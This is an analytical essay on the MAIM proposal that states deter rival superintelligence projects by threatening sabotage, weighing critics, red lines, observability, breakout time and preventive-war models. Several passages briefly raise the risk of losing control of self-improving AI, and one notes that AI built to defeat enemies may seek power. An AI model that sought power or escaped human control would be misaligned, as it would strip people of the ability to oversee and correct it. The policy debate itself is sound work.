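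None of these experiments combines sabotage with a danger that comes from the competition itself and falls on everyone. A strike between equally armed players ruins both, but the damage comes from the attack, and the weapons are harmless until used. Researchers could fill this gap by adding a shared risk to a tournament like Harbring and Irlenbusch's. Everyone would lose their earnings with a probability that rose with the group's total output, as in Case A of the worked model, or with its total effort, as in Case B. Comparing groups with and without the option to sabotage would show whether sabotage made the loss less likely, and whether people who could gain nothing by winning would still use it to protect themselves.

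## The proposal to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage

In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed that states make clear which AI projects they would sabotage, in the hope that nobody would ever test the threat. The players in the arms-race experiment, by contrast, could not tell each other what would provoke a strike.

### The argument and the measures that go with it

The argument rests on two fears about superintelligence, that its owner would dominate every other state and that nobody would control it. An owner might develop weapons that no rival could match, and perhaps a way to disable rivals' nuclear forces. A government that expects others to sabotage its project for either reason has little incentive to start it.

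Hendrycks and colleagues believe that states are already approaching this situation, whether or not anyone adopts it as a policy. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain why in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. Leading projects need billions of dollars of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories had poor security at the time, and powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. Intelligence agencies and cyber commands also need little encouragement to spy on a rival's AI projects and prepare to disrupt them, because that is their job.

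The possible responses form an escalation ladder, a sequence of increasingly severe measures. They range from espionage and covert sabotage, through open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres, to hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. A ladder gives the rival a chance to back down at each step. It also suits an attacker who doesn't know which measures will work and would rather try the milder ones first.

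Several measures are meant to keep this arrangement stable. States would explain their escalation ladders to each other in advance. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and allow enough inspection for rivals to tell a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary consumer service. They would also avoid protecting their projects so heavily that they seemed to be preparing such a bid. Hendrycks and Khoja don't expect deterrence to last indefinitely, but they want it to hold for some years, until states can move to a system they can verify.

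Wildeford and Delaney complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that it is unclear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. It is both, and one could be right while the other is wrong. Rivals might sabotage each other's projects even if it were unwise, or fail to do so even if it would make everyone safer.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack crosses an obvious line, the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it, the victim's own weapons will probably survive, and the retaliation will probably succeed. The weapons are hard to lose control of, and both sides understand all this. They find that MAIM lacks the obvious line, visibility, a known attacker and shared understanding, and they consider the other three features doubtful.

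Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to disable a rival's project before the project can be used. The threat doesn't depend on either side's weapons surviving a first strike. Nor does it depend on identifying the attacker, because a government has less reason to start a project it expects someone to wreck.

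The reply is sound on retaliation but less convincing on attribution, because Hendrycks and Khoja also want early, mild sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. A government can't take a failed experiment as a warning unless it knows the failure was sabotage, and it can't negotiate with the saboteur without knowing who that was.

A second line of criticism draws on the general theory of deterrence rather than the nuclear comparison. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, makes it in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay that gives his views and not those of the whole institute. He asks whether a state could reach superintelligence without crossing the red line, and whether rivals could monitor that line and communicate it clearly. The threatening state must also be able and willing to act, the expected harm must outweigh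 what the rival hopes to gain, and the rival must respond to incentives at all. He concludes that MAIM falls short on most of these points, though he agrees that states won't do nothing while a rival builds superintelligence.

### Seeing a dangerous project in time

A state that relies on sabotage can miss a real bid for superintelligence or attack a harmless project. Jason Ross Arnold examines both mistakes in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. In one of his examples, American officials mistake a Chinese stockpile of advanced chips, meant for a national cloud-computing service, for a dash to superintelligence.

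Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest to watch, but Arnold doubts that watching them is enough to judge a rival's progress. New algorithms, new designs and more efficient use of data can matter as much, and they leave few traces visible to satellites. He cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model of January 2025 needed far less money and infrastructure than comparable American models. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said that it had surprised them.

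Rivals would also have many sites to watch. Arnold counted at least a dozen laboratories developing leading models in the United States alone, some of them spread over several sites. He thinks China can monitor its rival more easily, because American laboratories are more open and less secure, although Chinese firms that publish their models reveal some of their progress. An agent who can see how far a project has come can often steal the work as well, and the target can't easily tell whether the agent came to monitor or to steal.

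Harmless projects could set off many false alarms. Suppose that intelligence agencies examine 1,000 build-ups of computing power, of which 50 are real bids for superintelligence. They correctly flag 90 per cent of the real bids and wrongly flag 10 per cent of the harmless build-ups. They would then raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about two alarms in three would be false even though the agencies judged nine cases in ten correctly. They could reduce false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence, but then they would miss more of the real bids or discover them later.

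Waiting is especially hard if AI progress is fast. Arnold describes a government that sees signs of a breakthrough and must either look for confirmation or attack at once. If it believes missing a real bid for dominance would leave it permanently dominated, it may attack on weak evidence. The rival can foresee this and may strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they blame the race rather than MAIM, because states would fear each other's projects even if nobody had proposed a policy of deterrence. They suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models. Inspections and regular talks would at least give such a country better information about its rivals' projects.

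This shows that the danger exists without MAIM, but not that threats reduce it. A state whose project is under threat has a new reason to hide it. Arnold expects such states to spread false information to look less advanced than they are. Inspections are supposed to solve this problem, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand them. MIRI's essay calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't see. Abecassis thinks the only way around this might be to threaten targets unconnected with dangerous AI, a form of blackmail that states would have good reason to resist.

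This circularity is less of a problem if espionage already gives states a partial view of their rivals' AI projects, as Hendrycks and Khoja assume. A state could then use what it knows to ask for more information. But that partial view may get worse as AI systems take over more of the research. Hendrycks and colleagues mention monitoring the activities of leading scientists, which would reveal less about a laboratory where machines do most of the work. The amount of computing power in use would still be informative, though an outsider might not be able to tell research from ordinary business.

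### Where to draw the red line

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states should deter an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research and development that runs entirely without people, so that AI systems design their own successors. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is the most likely way for one state to pull far ahead of the others, even from a lead of a few months. It is also a likely way to lose control, because people would be supervising very little of the work. A red line at this point would therefore address both the fear that one state will dominate the others and the fear of an accident.

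Deterrence is difficult here because laboratories can approach full automation gradually. A laboratory that handed another 5 percentage points of its research to AI systems every month would go from 20 to 95 per cent in 15 months, without any step looking much larger than the last. Diplomats call this salami slicing, and MIRI's essay compares it to the incremental tactics seen in Ukraine and Taiwan. A rival that objected only to complete automation would have to act at the last moment, but objecting at 40 per cent would mean threatening an attack over something many companies do.

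Setting the threshold for sabotage at an earlier and more dangerous-looking ability, such as skill in AI research, creates other problems. Abecassis points out that a model built to be good at programming will probably be good at AI research too, even if its makers didn't intend it. Developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can improve it considerably after its main training with further training or better tools. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge all this from outside.

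Commentators disagree about how much time a rival would have after the line was crossed. Abecassis finds it plausible that a recursion could reach superintelligence too quickly for others to notice and respond, and Arnold mentions a possible takeoff within days or even hours. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have the process taking months to years, which would leave plenty of time.

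Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI give a more useful way to judge this in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. Rivals must be able to detect and stop a project within its breakout time, the time it needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. If a recursion takes six months, and a government needs two months to notice it, one to decide and one to act, it has two months to spare. If the recursion takes three months, the same government is a month too late. Once AI systems can automate research, breakout times could be very short even for projects with little computing power. Barnett and Scher suggest that states might then have to delete those systems and go back to weaker ones, and it would be difficult to verify that they had.

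Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test it. Laws also work despite vague words such as "reasonable". States could begin with deliberate ambiguity and clarify their positions in talks as the technology developed, although Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would be useless. Delaney's December 2025 review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, adds the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Russia doesn't know exactly which incursions would get a plane shot down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO would never shoot one down.

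In these examples, however, the act is obvious and only the response is uncertain. People notice when the electricity fails, and radar shows an aircraft crossing a border. Uncertainty about the response can make a cautious rival stay well within the limits. With an AI project, the victim may be unsure whether the act has taken place, and the offender may believe that it has stayed within the limits. This makes it more likely that a state will attack a rival that thought it was complying.

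Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Both are easier to see than progress in software, and a violation would leave more time to respond. But such a line would hold back many useful kinds of AI along with the dangerous ones, and would require far more restraint than governments have so far been willing to accept. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a line drawn at a recursion turned out to be too close to superintelligence, the inspections set up under MAIM could help states agree on limits with a wider safety margin.

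### Stopping a project or only delaying it

Deterrence by denial works only if the rival expects its project to fail, and the threat of sabotage may not create that expectation. MIRI's essay points out that developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they have a good chance of noticing interference and can then return to an earlier saved version. Attacks on hardware would have to reach many machines of different makes, run by different organisations. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state can rebuild a destroyed data centre, move the work elsewhere or spread it over several sites.

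Abecassis also draws on tabletop exercises, in which people play the governments and companies in an imagined AI race. Players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret. This slowed the work, but he had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped it. He calls this a limited sample, and a game's outcome depends heavily on what its designers believe about sabotage.

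Software improvements also limit how long a delay can last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that attacks on large data centres can't stop researchers from finding more efficient methods, so deterrence could slow AI progress for a time but not halt it permanently. A reader commenting on Delaney's review estimates that efficiency improves about threefold each year. At that rate, a training run that costs a billion dollars today would cost about four million in five years, and a government could hide it much more easily.

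The same rate gives a rough estimate of how long a state would take to recover from an attack. Suppose that a project's progress depends on its computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its software, and that the state can't replace any hardware it loses. Destroying half of the hardware would then set the project back by about seven and a half months, and destroying nine-tenths would set it back by about two years and one month. New chips would shorten these delays, and AI systems could also shorten them if they were already speeding up the research. A shortage of computing power for experiments would lengthen the delays, because researchers use experiments to find better methods.

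Hendrycks and Khoja give two answers. First, a state that disperses or fortifies a project spends time and money it would otherwise spend on progress, so the threat slows the project even if nobody carries it out. Second, deterrence can be useful even if it doesn't make a rival give up. If states threaten sabotage only against especially risky methods, such as a recursion, a determined rival may choose a safer route.

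Suppose, for example, that a rival values a fast, fully automated route to superintelligence at 60 and a slower route under human supervision at 40. Without a threat, it takes the fast route. If sabotage would stop the fast route half the time and leave the slow one alone, the fast route is worth 30, and the rival switches. The threat doesn't stop the rival from seeking superintelligence, but it may make an accident less likely. It has this benefit only if the rival believes that the slower route is safe from attack, so a state that threatened both routes equally would lose it.

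The delay a saboteur needs depends on what it fears. A state that fears domination may need only enough time to catch up, and it could also protect itself by stealing the rival's model. Another reader, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, counts theft as sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two sides. But theft does not reduce the danger of losing control of a hazardous system, since two governments would then have it instead of one.

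A delay helps a state that fears an AI accident only if somebody uses the time to make AI safer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see time for safety work as the main attraction of deterrence. But they also warn that governments threatening each other may want AI systems that can defeat a powerful enemy, and that systems built for that purpose may be more inclined to seek power. They can't say whether the extra time or the extra hostility would matter more.

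AI that is good at finding weaknesses in software makes all these estimates less certain, because it helps both sides. An attacker can use it to find a way into a project, and a developer can use it to find and repair the same weakness first. Barnett and Scher raise the possibility that victims will learn to block each method of attack after it is used, so a state might eventually have none left. It would then have only missiles, which is the unstable situation that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn about. A government might fire on a site after wrongly concluding that its rival was training an advanced system there, perhaps because the rival had begun to hide its work.

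### Whether a state would carry out the threat

A government might see a dangerous project, have the means to stop it and still do nothing. Wildeford and Delaney point out that countries regard training an AI system as normal business and a missile attack on a data centre as an outrage. For MAIM to work, that view would have to change a great deal. Leaders would also have to be very confident that superintelligence was coming and would be decisive before they would risk a war to stop it.

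A country threatened with sabotage can also threaten to retaliate. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the United States said that it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders could decide that they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use a similar American warning to show that ambiguous threats work. If vague American warnings have protected the power grid, they might also protect American data centres, and China's threat to sabotage them would be much weaker.

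Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as the stakes become clear. They write that the idea of nuclear deterrence would have seemed absurd to many people in 1930. They also reject the charge by RAND analysts that threatening sabotage is coercive. In their view, the state that seeks total dominance is the aggressor, and a threat to stop it is self-defence. They think that American national security analysts already understand the stakes and that Chinese analysts are just as alert.

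However, the analysts who understand a danger don't decide whether to go to war over it. An intelligence agency can secretly prepare an attack for years at little political risk, but a president or party leader who orders one has to answer for what follows. Escalating one step at a time might help, since each mild attack would show some resolve, but it would also give the rival time to protect itself.

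Both governments also have to believe in MAIM before it can restrain them, as *Against racing to AGI* argues. A government that has never taken MAIM seriously won't be deterred by it, and may treat the first attack as unprovoked aggression.

Most of what these writers say about China is inference. Delaney reasons mainly from China's interests, capabilities and past conduct. He notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence, which would make them less likely to attack in time. China has also issued many "final warnings" without acting on them, so the United States might mistake a real threat for a bluff. A reader of his review doubts that senior party officials would risk a war over an idea they found outlandish, especially while Chinese technology companies kept assuring the officials that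 they were only slightly behind.

### Putting the probabilities together

MAIM works only if several conditions hold at once, so it is less likely to work than any one of them is to be met. Rivals must see a project in time, agree that it has crossed a line, and be both able and willing to stop it. If each of these four conditions had an independent 80 per cent chance of holding, all four would hold only about 41 per cent of the time.

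Wildeford and Delaney give no figure in their joint article, but Delaney offers one in his later review. He assumes that the United States is ahead and China is the potential saboteur, and breaks the argument into three steps:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 per cent).
- If so, China takes action that delays American AI development by at least six months (60 per cent).
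- If both are true, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

Multiplying the three gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 per cent. The same figures give the probability of each way the chain could break.

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to be disempowered | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects it but does not cause a six-month delay | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
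| China causes the delay, but the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |

The third row is the most dangerous. On these figures, MAIM succeeds one time in four, but about one time in six it leads to sabotage against a nuclear-armed country that refuses to give way. The fourth row includes cases in which the United States stops only after China attacks, so it doesn't measure deterrence alone. Delaney notes, however, that a government that expected to back down eventually might choose not to race at all.

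Multiplying is correct here because each figure is the probability of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. Estimating the steps separately and multiplying the results would be wrong if the steps tend to occur together. For example, if two conditions each hold 60 per cent of the time and always hold together, both are true 60 per cent of the time, but multiplying would give 36 per cent. This matters for MAIM because a Chinese government convinced that it faced domination would also be more willing to attack.

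The figures are one person's judgement, and small changes to them have a large effect on the result. Raising each by ten percentage points gives about 39 per cent, and lowering each by ten gives 15 per cent. A reader of the review puts the three figures at 90, 95 and 70 per cent, which gives about 60 per cent, but only for low-level sabotage such as cyberattacks. For direct strikes, the reader lowers the second figure to 20 per cent, which gives about 13 per cent. The reader expects a long period of persistent but limited sabotage that delays superintelligence by a few years at most. That would resemble the tabletop exercises more than the mutual restraint Hendrycks and colleagues hope for.

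### Open to rivals but closed to thieves

Under MAIM, states are supposed to leave their most valuable projects vulnerable. One difficulty is what international relations scholars call a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe. A government might move a data centre underground only to protect it from sabotage, but its rivals may think it is preparing to build superintelligence where nobody can stop it, and decide to attack while they still can.

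Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a rival fortifies its project in this way and also refuses inspections and talks, despite mild attacks meant as warnings, others will have ample proof of its hostile intentions. But a state with no hostile intentions might also respond to repeated attacks by strengthening its defences, and it might refuse to let the attackers inspect what was left. A refusal is better evidence of hostile intentions if it comes before the attacks.

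The need for ordinary security makes it harder to deter projects by threatening sabotage. In the scenario that Barnett and Scher call "Threat of Sabotage", projects need enough protection to keep their models away from terrorists and other private groups, but not so much that rival states can no longer watch and disrupt them. This works only if states have abilities that private groups lack. That gap narrows as AI gives ordinary hackers abilities that only governments used to have. A project might then have to choose between letting in criminals and shutting out the states whose access deterrence depends on.

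People who want MAIM to succeed and people who want the United States to win the race therefore give opposite advice on security. Delaney suggests that the first group should not aim for the highest level of cybersecurity, meant to resist even the most capable states, and should build data centres in remote places. The second group should fortify data centres, learn to train models across many sites and commit the country to severe retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney think this course is risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed limits. It would preserve the chance of an American victory, which some in Washington may be unwilling to give up.

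Companies could undermine MAIM even if no government openly rejects it, because they have commercial reasons to protect their secrets and spread their computing over several sites. Each decision might be sensible on its own, but together they could remove the vulnerability to sabotage that deterrence depends on.

### From threats to a verified agreement

Many of the problems described so far arise because states act alone and have only their spies to rely on. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that deterrence would be more stable with inspections, and they argue that threats are a realistic way to get them. A state is unlikely to agree to a voluntary halt if it can't detect and stop a rival that cheats. The ability to sabotage gives it a way to stop the rival, and the fear of sabotage gives governments a reason to develop ways to detect cheating, such as confirming where chips are or using AI to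 help inspect a data centre.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also treats sabotage as a possible stage on the way to an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means for states to halt dangerous AI work everywhere if they decide to. Barnett and Scher, who want states to build one, compare the steps towards it to earlier arms agreements. The Treaty on Open Skies let countries fly reconnaissance aircraft over each other's territory, and the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty committed the major powers to smaller fleets. An early agreement on AI might prohibit data centres in bunkers or on submarines, or track the location of all advanced chips before anyone could hide many of them.

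Such an agreement could even set out a procedure for sabotage that both sides accept. Barnett and Scher ask what an acceptable version of placing bombs under each other's data centres would look like. One answer would be a switch that let a rival cut off a project's computing power. It would stop the work without destroying anything, and using it by mistake would delay the project but kill no one. The switch would have to resist tampering by the host country, and neither side would want the other to be able to shut down hospitals or banks that used the same machines.

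More than two governments could share this power by jointly overseeing the largest data centres, with each able to stop work there. This would make it harder for any one of them to dominate and give countries without leading AI companies a reason to join. But each additional switch adds to the risk of a mistaken shutdown. If each of five governments had a 2 per cent chance of making this mistake in a given year, the chance of at least one mistaken shutdown would be almost 10 per cent. That would be tolerable for a switch that can be reversed, but far more serious if the governments were using missiles.

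Barnett and Scher are unsure whether a regime based on threats would last long enough to become an agreement. They rate the risk of losing control of AI under such a regime as medium and the risk of war as high. They reverse these ratings for a world in which governments mostly leave AI companies alone. Only the Off Switch, followed by a halt, gets a low rating for both risks, and they acknowledge that it would be difficult to achieve. They also doubt that removing the fear of domination would be enough. Even if the United States and China could somehow promise never to use AI to overpower each other, companies in both countries might still rush to build superintelligence for the money.

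## Whether threats of sabotage lead to war

Until states have such an agreement, a government that has threatened a rival's AI project may have to choose between carrying out the threat and letting the rival grow stronger. The rival may strike first to protect its project, or either side may blame the other for an accidental failure. Any of these could start a war that neither government wanted.

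### When a declining state attacks

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided between them, so it is puzzling that they ever fail to agree on a division. One of James Fearon's answers, in his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, was the commitment problem, which is that a rising state cannot credibly promise restraint. Tingley later tested this problem in the laboratory. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traced the failure to agree to large and rapid shifts in power.

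In a simplified version, two states divide something worth 1 in every period. The declining state would win a war today with probability p and keep everything afterwards. Averaged over all periods, the war would cost it c, so war is worth p − c. If it chooses peace, the most the rising state can give it today is everything. From the next period on, it gets only a reduced share, q. If the declining state gives the future a weight of δ and today a weight of 1 − δ, it attacks when

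p − c > (1 − δ) + δq

With p = 0.5, c = 0.2 and δ = 0.9, war is worth 0.3 to the declining state and peace is worth at most 0.1 + 0.9q, where q is the share it expects later. It therefore attacks if q is below about 0.22. A lasting share of 0.3 would satisfy it and leave the rising state with 0.7, more than the rising state could expect from a war. But nobody can make the rising state keep a promise to give it that share.

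The speed of the shift matters because the rising state only has to offer what its rival could get by fighting at that moment. If the declining state's chance of winning falls from 50 to 40 per cent in one period, its later share is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, and it attacks at once. If the same fall takes two periods, the rising state can avoid war by giving its rival 75 per cent of the total in the first period and 70 per cent in the second. Gradual progress in AI would leave time for such concessions, but a project that improved itself within months might not.

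The cost of war also changes the threshold:

| Cost of war (c) | Value of war (p − c) | Later share below which the state attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.67 |

The first row resembles covert sabotage by a government that expects to get away with it. An attack that seems likely to do the attacker little harm is tempting even if the expected decline is modest, and the government may learn how much harm it will suffer only when the victim retaliates. The last row resembles nuclear war. Even an expected share of zero would not justify an attack that did the attacker so much harm, so a government that feared only for its influence would accept its decline.

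Fear for survival can undo this restraint. A negative share means that the state expects to lose things it was never bargaining over, such as its independence or the lives of its people. When c is 1, a state that expects a later loss above about 0.67 prefers even nuclear war to peace. Suppose leaders think they will keep half of the total unless a rival's superintelligence destroys their state. They attack once they think destruction is more than 78 per cent likely if they count it as a loss of 1, or more than about 21 per cent likely if they count it as a loss of 5.

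Whether threats of sabotage lead to war also depends on what the threatening state fears. The commitment problem applies if it fears domination by its rival. But if it fears an AI that nobody could control, the rival has its own reason not to build one, provided that the rival also believes in the danger.

### What would make AI a cause of preventive war

Burdette and Demelash developed a framework of this kind for AGI. In issue 430 of his AI newsletter, *Import AI*, Jack Clark (2025) quotes the framework's four variables: the expected shift in the balance of power, the effectiveness of different preventive strategies, their costs, and how inevitable leaders consider conflict with the rival. These correspond roughly to the fall in the declining state's share, its chance of success, the cost of war, and its beliefs about how a stronger rival would behave.

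The expected shift depends on how quickly AGI would change economies and armed forces. If it spread slowly, as most technologies have, a state that came second could hope to catch up. The study finds preventive attack most likely if leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the changes to come fast and the first state to develop AGI to keep its lead.

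An attack is more likely to work if developing AGI depends on a few enormous data centres. Burdette and Demelash therefore suggest dispersing and hardening facilities and building in redundancy. In the example above, cutting the attacker's chance of success from 50 to 30 per cent lowers the threshold from 0.22 to zero, so the state would no longer attack even if it expected to lose its whole share.

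The costs include the risk of escalation. According to the passages Clark quotes, leaders might take that risk if they believed that their enemies were committed to destroying them and that they could use force without starting a general war that might destroy them anyway. The fourth variable covers more than armed conflict, because a state may also expect a stronger rival to make excessive demands that the state could no longer refuse. Those demands would lower its later share without any fighting.

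Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The retitled version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, repeats both findings.

Under the inequality, a monopolist might be more dangerous than a state that is behind. Suppose that AGI gives a state a 90 per cent chance of winning a war and cuts the cost of war to 0.1. The state would then attack rather than see its share fall below about 0.78, so it would start a war if it expected to have to share power equally. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, likewise says that a country that could use AGI to perfect missiles and overwhelm cyber defences might attack before its rivals had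 AGI. But if the rival could still inflict a cost of 1, the state in the example would not attack just to keep its monopoly.

The low estimate for war shouldn't be read as an estimate of w, the chance in the total-risk formula that a strike leads to war. Preventive attacks might be rare because leaders expect them to escalate. A state committed to sabotaging dangerous projects would attack in cases where it would otherwise hold back, and those might be the cases most likely to end in war.

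RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* argues that uncertainty about how powerful AGI will be could make leaders fear the worst, but could also make them hesitate to take great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear. The paper classifies the ways a state might respond to a rival that seems about to win the race, concentrating on actions that would undermine the rival's AI development. It also considers what a state that already had AGI would do when others challenged its dominance. It uses earlier power shifts and the spread of nuclear weapons to identify what might influence these decisions.

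In the example with a war cost of 0.2, suppose leaders expect to keep half of the total unless the rival's project leaves them with nothing. They attack if they think the chance of being left with nothing is above about 56 per cent. Two equally cautious advisers could give opposite advice about the same project if one put that chance at 40 per cent and the other at 70 per cent.

Clark sees a dilemma in the finding that belief in AGI's power makes attacks more likely. Experts who tell governments how much AI could change the world may also give them a reason to attack. But keeping leaders ignorant would be no safer if it kept them from preparing for an accident.

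### Whether nuclear weapons would still restrain the rivals

Nuclear weapons would no longer restrain rivals if AI could disarm a nuclear state. Fearon doubts that it could, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A disarming first strike would have to find and destroy almost every weapon at once, and nobody could test it realistically beforehand. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, keep its systems off outside networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon expects similar difficulties with a perfect missile defence. He therefore thinks that even a state with an enormous economic and military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. He worries more that AGI could help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction.

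In the same volume, Karl Mueller and Miles Brundage warn, as Rendall and colleagues do, that even a mistaken fear of being disarmed could lead a state to strike first. Better knowledge of nuclear defences could calm such fears, but a government keeps secret most of the details that would reassure its own leaders.

Rendall and colleagues (October 2026) doubt that either superpower would start a preventive war, but they think one would be more likely if a rival's AI were clearly and rapidly improving itself. The state falling behind would then expect a sudden and very large loss, and it would have clear evidence of the project it feared. Hendrycks and colleagues would want a threat of sabotage to be credible under these same two conditions.

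A race could also raise the risk of war without any attack on an AI project. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and its disputed status already causes tension between the United States and China. Rendall and colleagues think that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. They also expect military AI to leave less time for decisions. A weaker state that was falling behind might even automate the decision to launch nuclear weapons, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent.

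Undiscovered sabotage is another danger. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state may enter a confrontation without knowing that cyberattacks have compromised its forces. Both sides may then expect to win. In the earlier example, two states that each believed they had a 70 per cent chance of victory would each value war at 0.5, so together they would demand everything there was to divide. If they were any more confident, no division would satisfy both. The saboteur could correct its rival's mistake by revealing what it had done, but the rival would then repair the damage.

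Transparency helps with this problem because it is one of information rather than commitment. It does much less for a state that correctly sees it is about to be overtaken, and may even encourage that state to attack by removing any doubt that this will happen.

### Whether it is safer to state the threat

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, assess MAIM as a policy for the United States and China. They doubt that either country could carry out the threat, and they argue that a state could prevent the attack if it reached superintelligence first. That gives the threatened state a reason to hurry and its rival a reason to strike before the danger is clear. They fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which both governments scrutinise ambiguous signs and expect the worst. Mazarr restates these objections in *Promoting Stability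 on the Path to Superintelligence*.

Hendrycks and Khoja defended their proposal by pointing out that MAIM differs from nuclear retaliation. Mazarr considers that difference a defect, because MAIM depends on both sides being able to strike first. The comparison with nuclear retaliation is a fair warning about crises, in which the ability to strike first is dangerous whatever its purpose, but it doesn't show whether governments would be less inclined to attack without MAIM.

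Supporters of MAIM, such as Hendrycks and Khoja, answer that the race creates this danger with or without a doctrine. *Against racing to AGI* also treats preventive war as a danger of the race. Rivals would also watch each other even if neither announced a doctrine. Delaney expects China to track American AI projects closely, because it has a strong interest in doing so and American security probably won't be good enough to prevent it. So a government that intends to attack in some circumstances might prevent a war by saying what those circumstances are.

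Announcing a threat can lower or raise the risk of an attack, depending on how clear the threat is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government may attack a rival's project if it crosses a certain line, whether or not the government has announced that line. If it says nothing, the rival has a 30 per cent chance of crossing the line by mistake, and the government then attacks half the time, so the risk of an attack is 15 per cent. An announcement stakes the government's reputation, so it now attacks nine times in ten when the line is crossed. If the announcement cuts the chance of a mistake to 10 per cent, the risk of an attack falls to 9 per cent. If the line is so vague that the chance of a mistake falls only to 20 per cent, the risk rises to 18 per cent.

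Stating the threat therefore reduces miscalculation only if the benefit of a clearer line outweighs the limits it puts on the government's freedom to choose its response. That is doubtful for now, given the difficulties described earlier in defining a red line for AI research. A government could get some of the benefit without a threat by privately telling its rival which activities it finds alarming and asking for an explanation when it sees them.

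### Strategies that don't rely on sabotage

Mueller's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues describes three ways a state can discourage an attack on its project. It can make an attack unlikely to succeed by hardening, hiding or duplicating its facilities. It can threaten to retaliate, though this threat is hard to make credible when the attack is limited or deniable. Or it can make peace more attractive, for example by being open about its work or sharing some of the technology. In the inequality, these measures respectively lower the attacker's chance of success, increase its losses and increase its later share.

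Mazarr combines versions of all three in a strategy he calls "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress. They could also work together on dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would improve its intelligence about AI projects abroad and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, it would make its society and AI industry resilient, through measures ranging from better cybersecurity to plans for keeping essential services running in a degraded state, and it would preserve its ability to retaliate.

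Mazarr's case depends on superintelligence arriving gradually. He expects it to come in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, with discoveries taking years to become products or weapons, so that no single moment would give one state complete dominance. He also says that most reports of Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition, in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. In the simplified model, a shift spread over enough periods doesn't lead to war, so Mazarr's conclusion follows if his forecast is right.

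If Mazarr is wrong and the change is sudden, the promise not to attack becomes weak. A state that sees itself falling behind can break it, just as a rising state can break a promise to be generous. Mazarr accepts that there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem, and that leaders who expect a rapid change might act on that belief even if it is mistaken. Resilience would still help, because it doesn't depend on anyone keeping a promise. But one resilience measure he suggests is concealing parts of a country's AI infrastructure, which a worried rival could mistake for preparation for a secret bid.

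Resilience is also central to *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026). Frelinger and Mueller draw on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War, and they want the United States to be able to ride out the arrival of AGI whatever course it takes. To do this, it would make its AI industry harder to disable and develop ways to counter any new military capabilities AI gives its adversaries.

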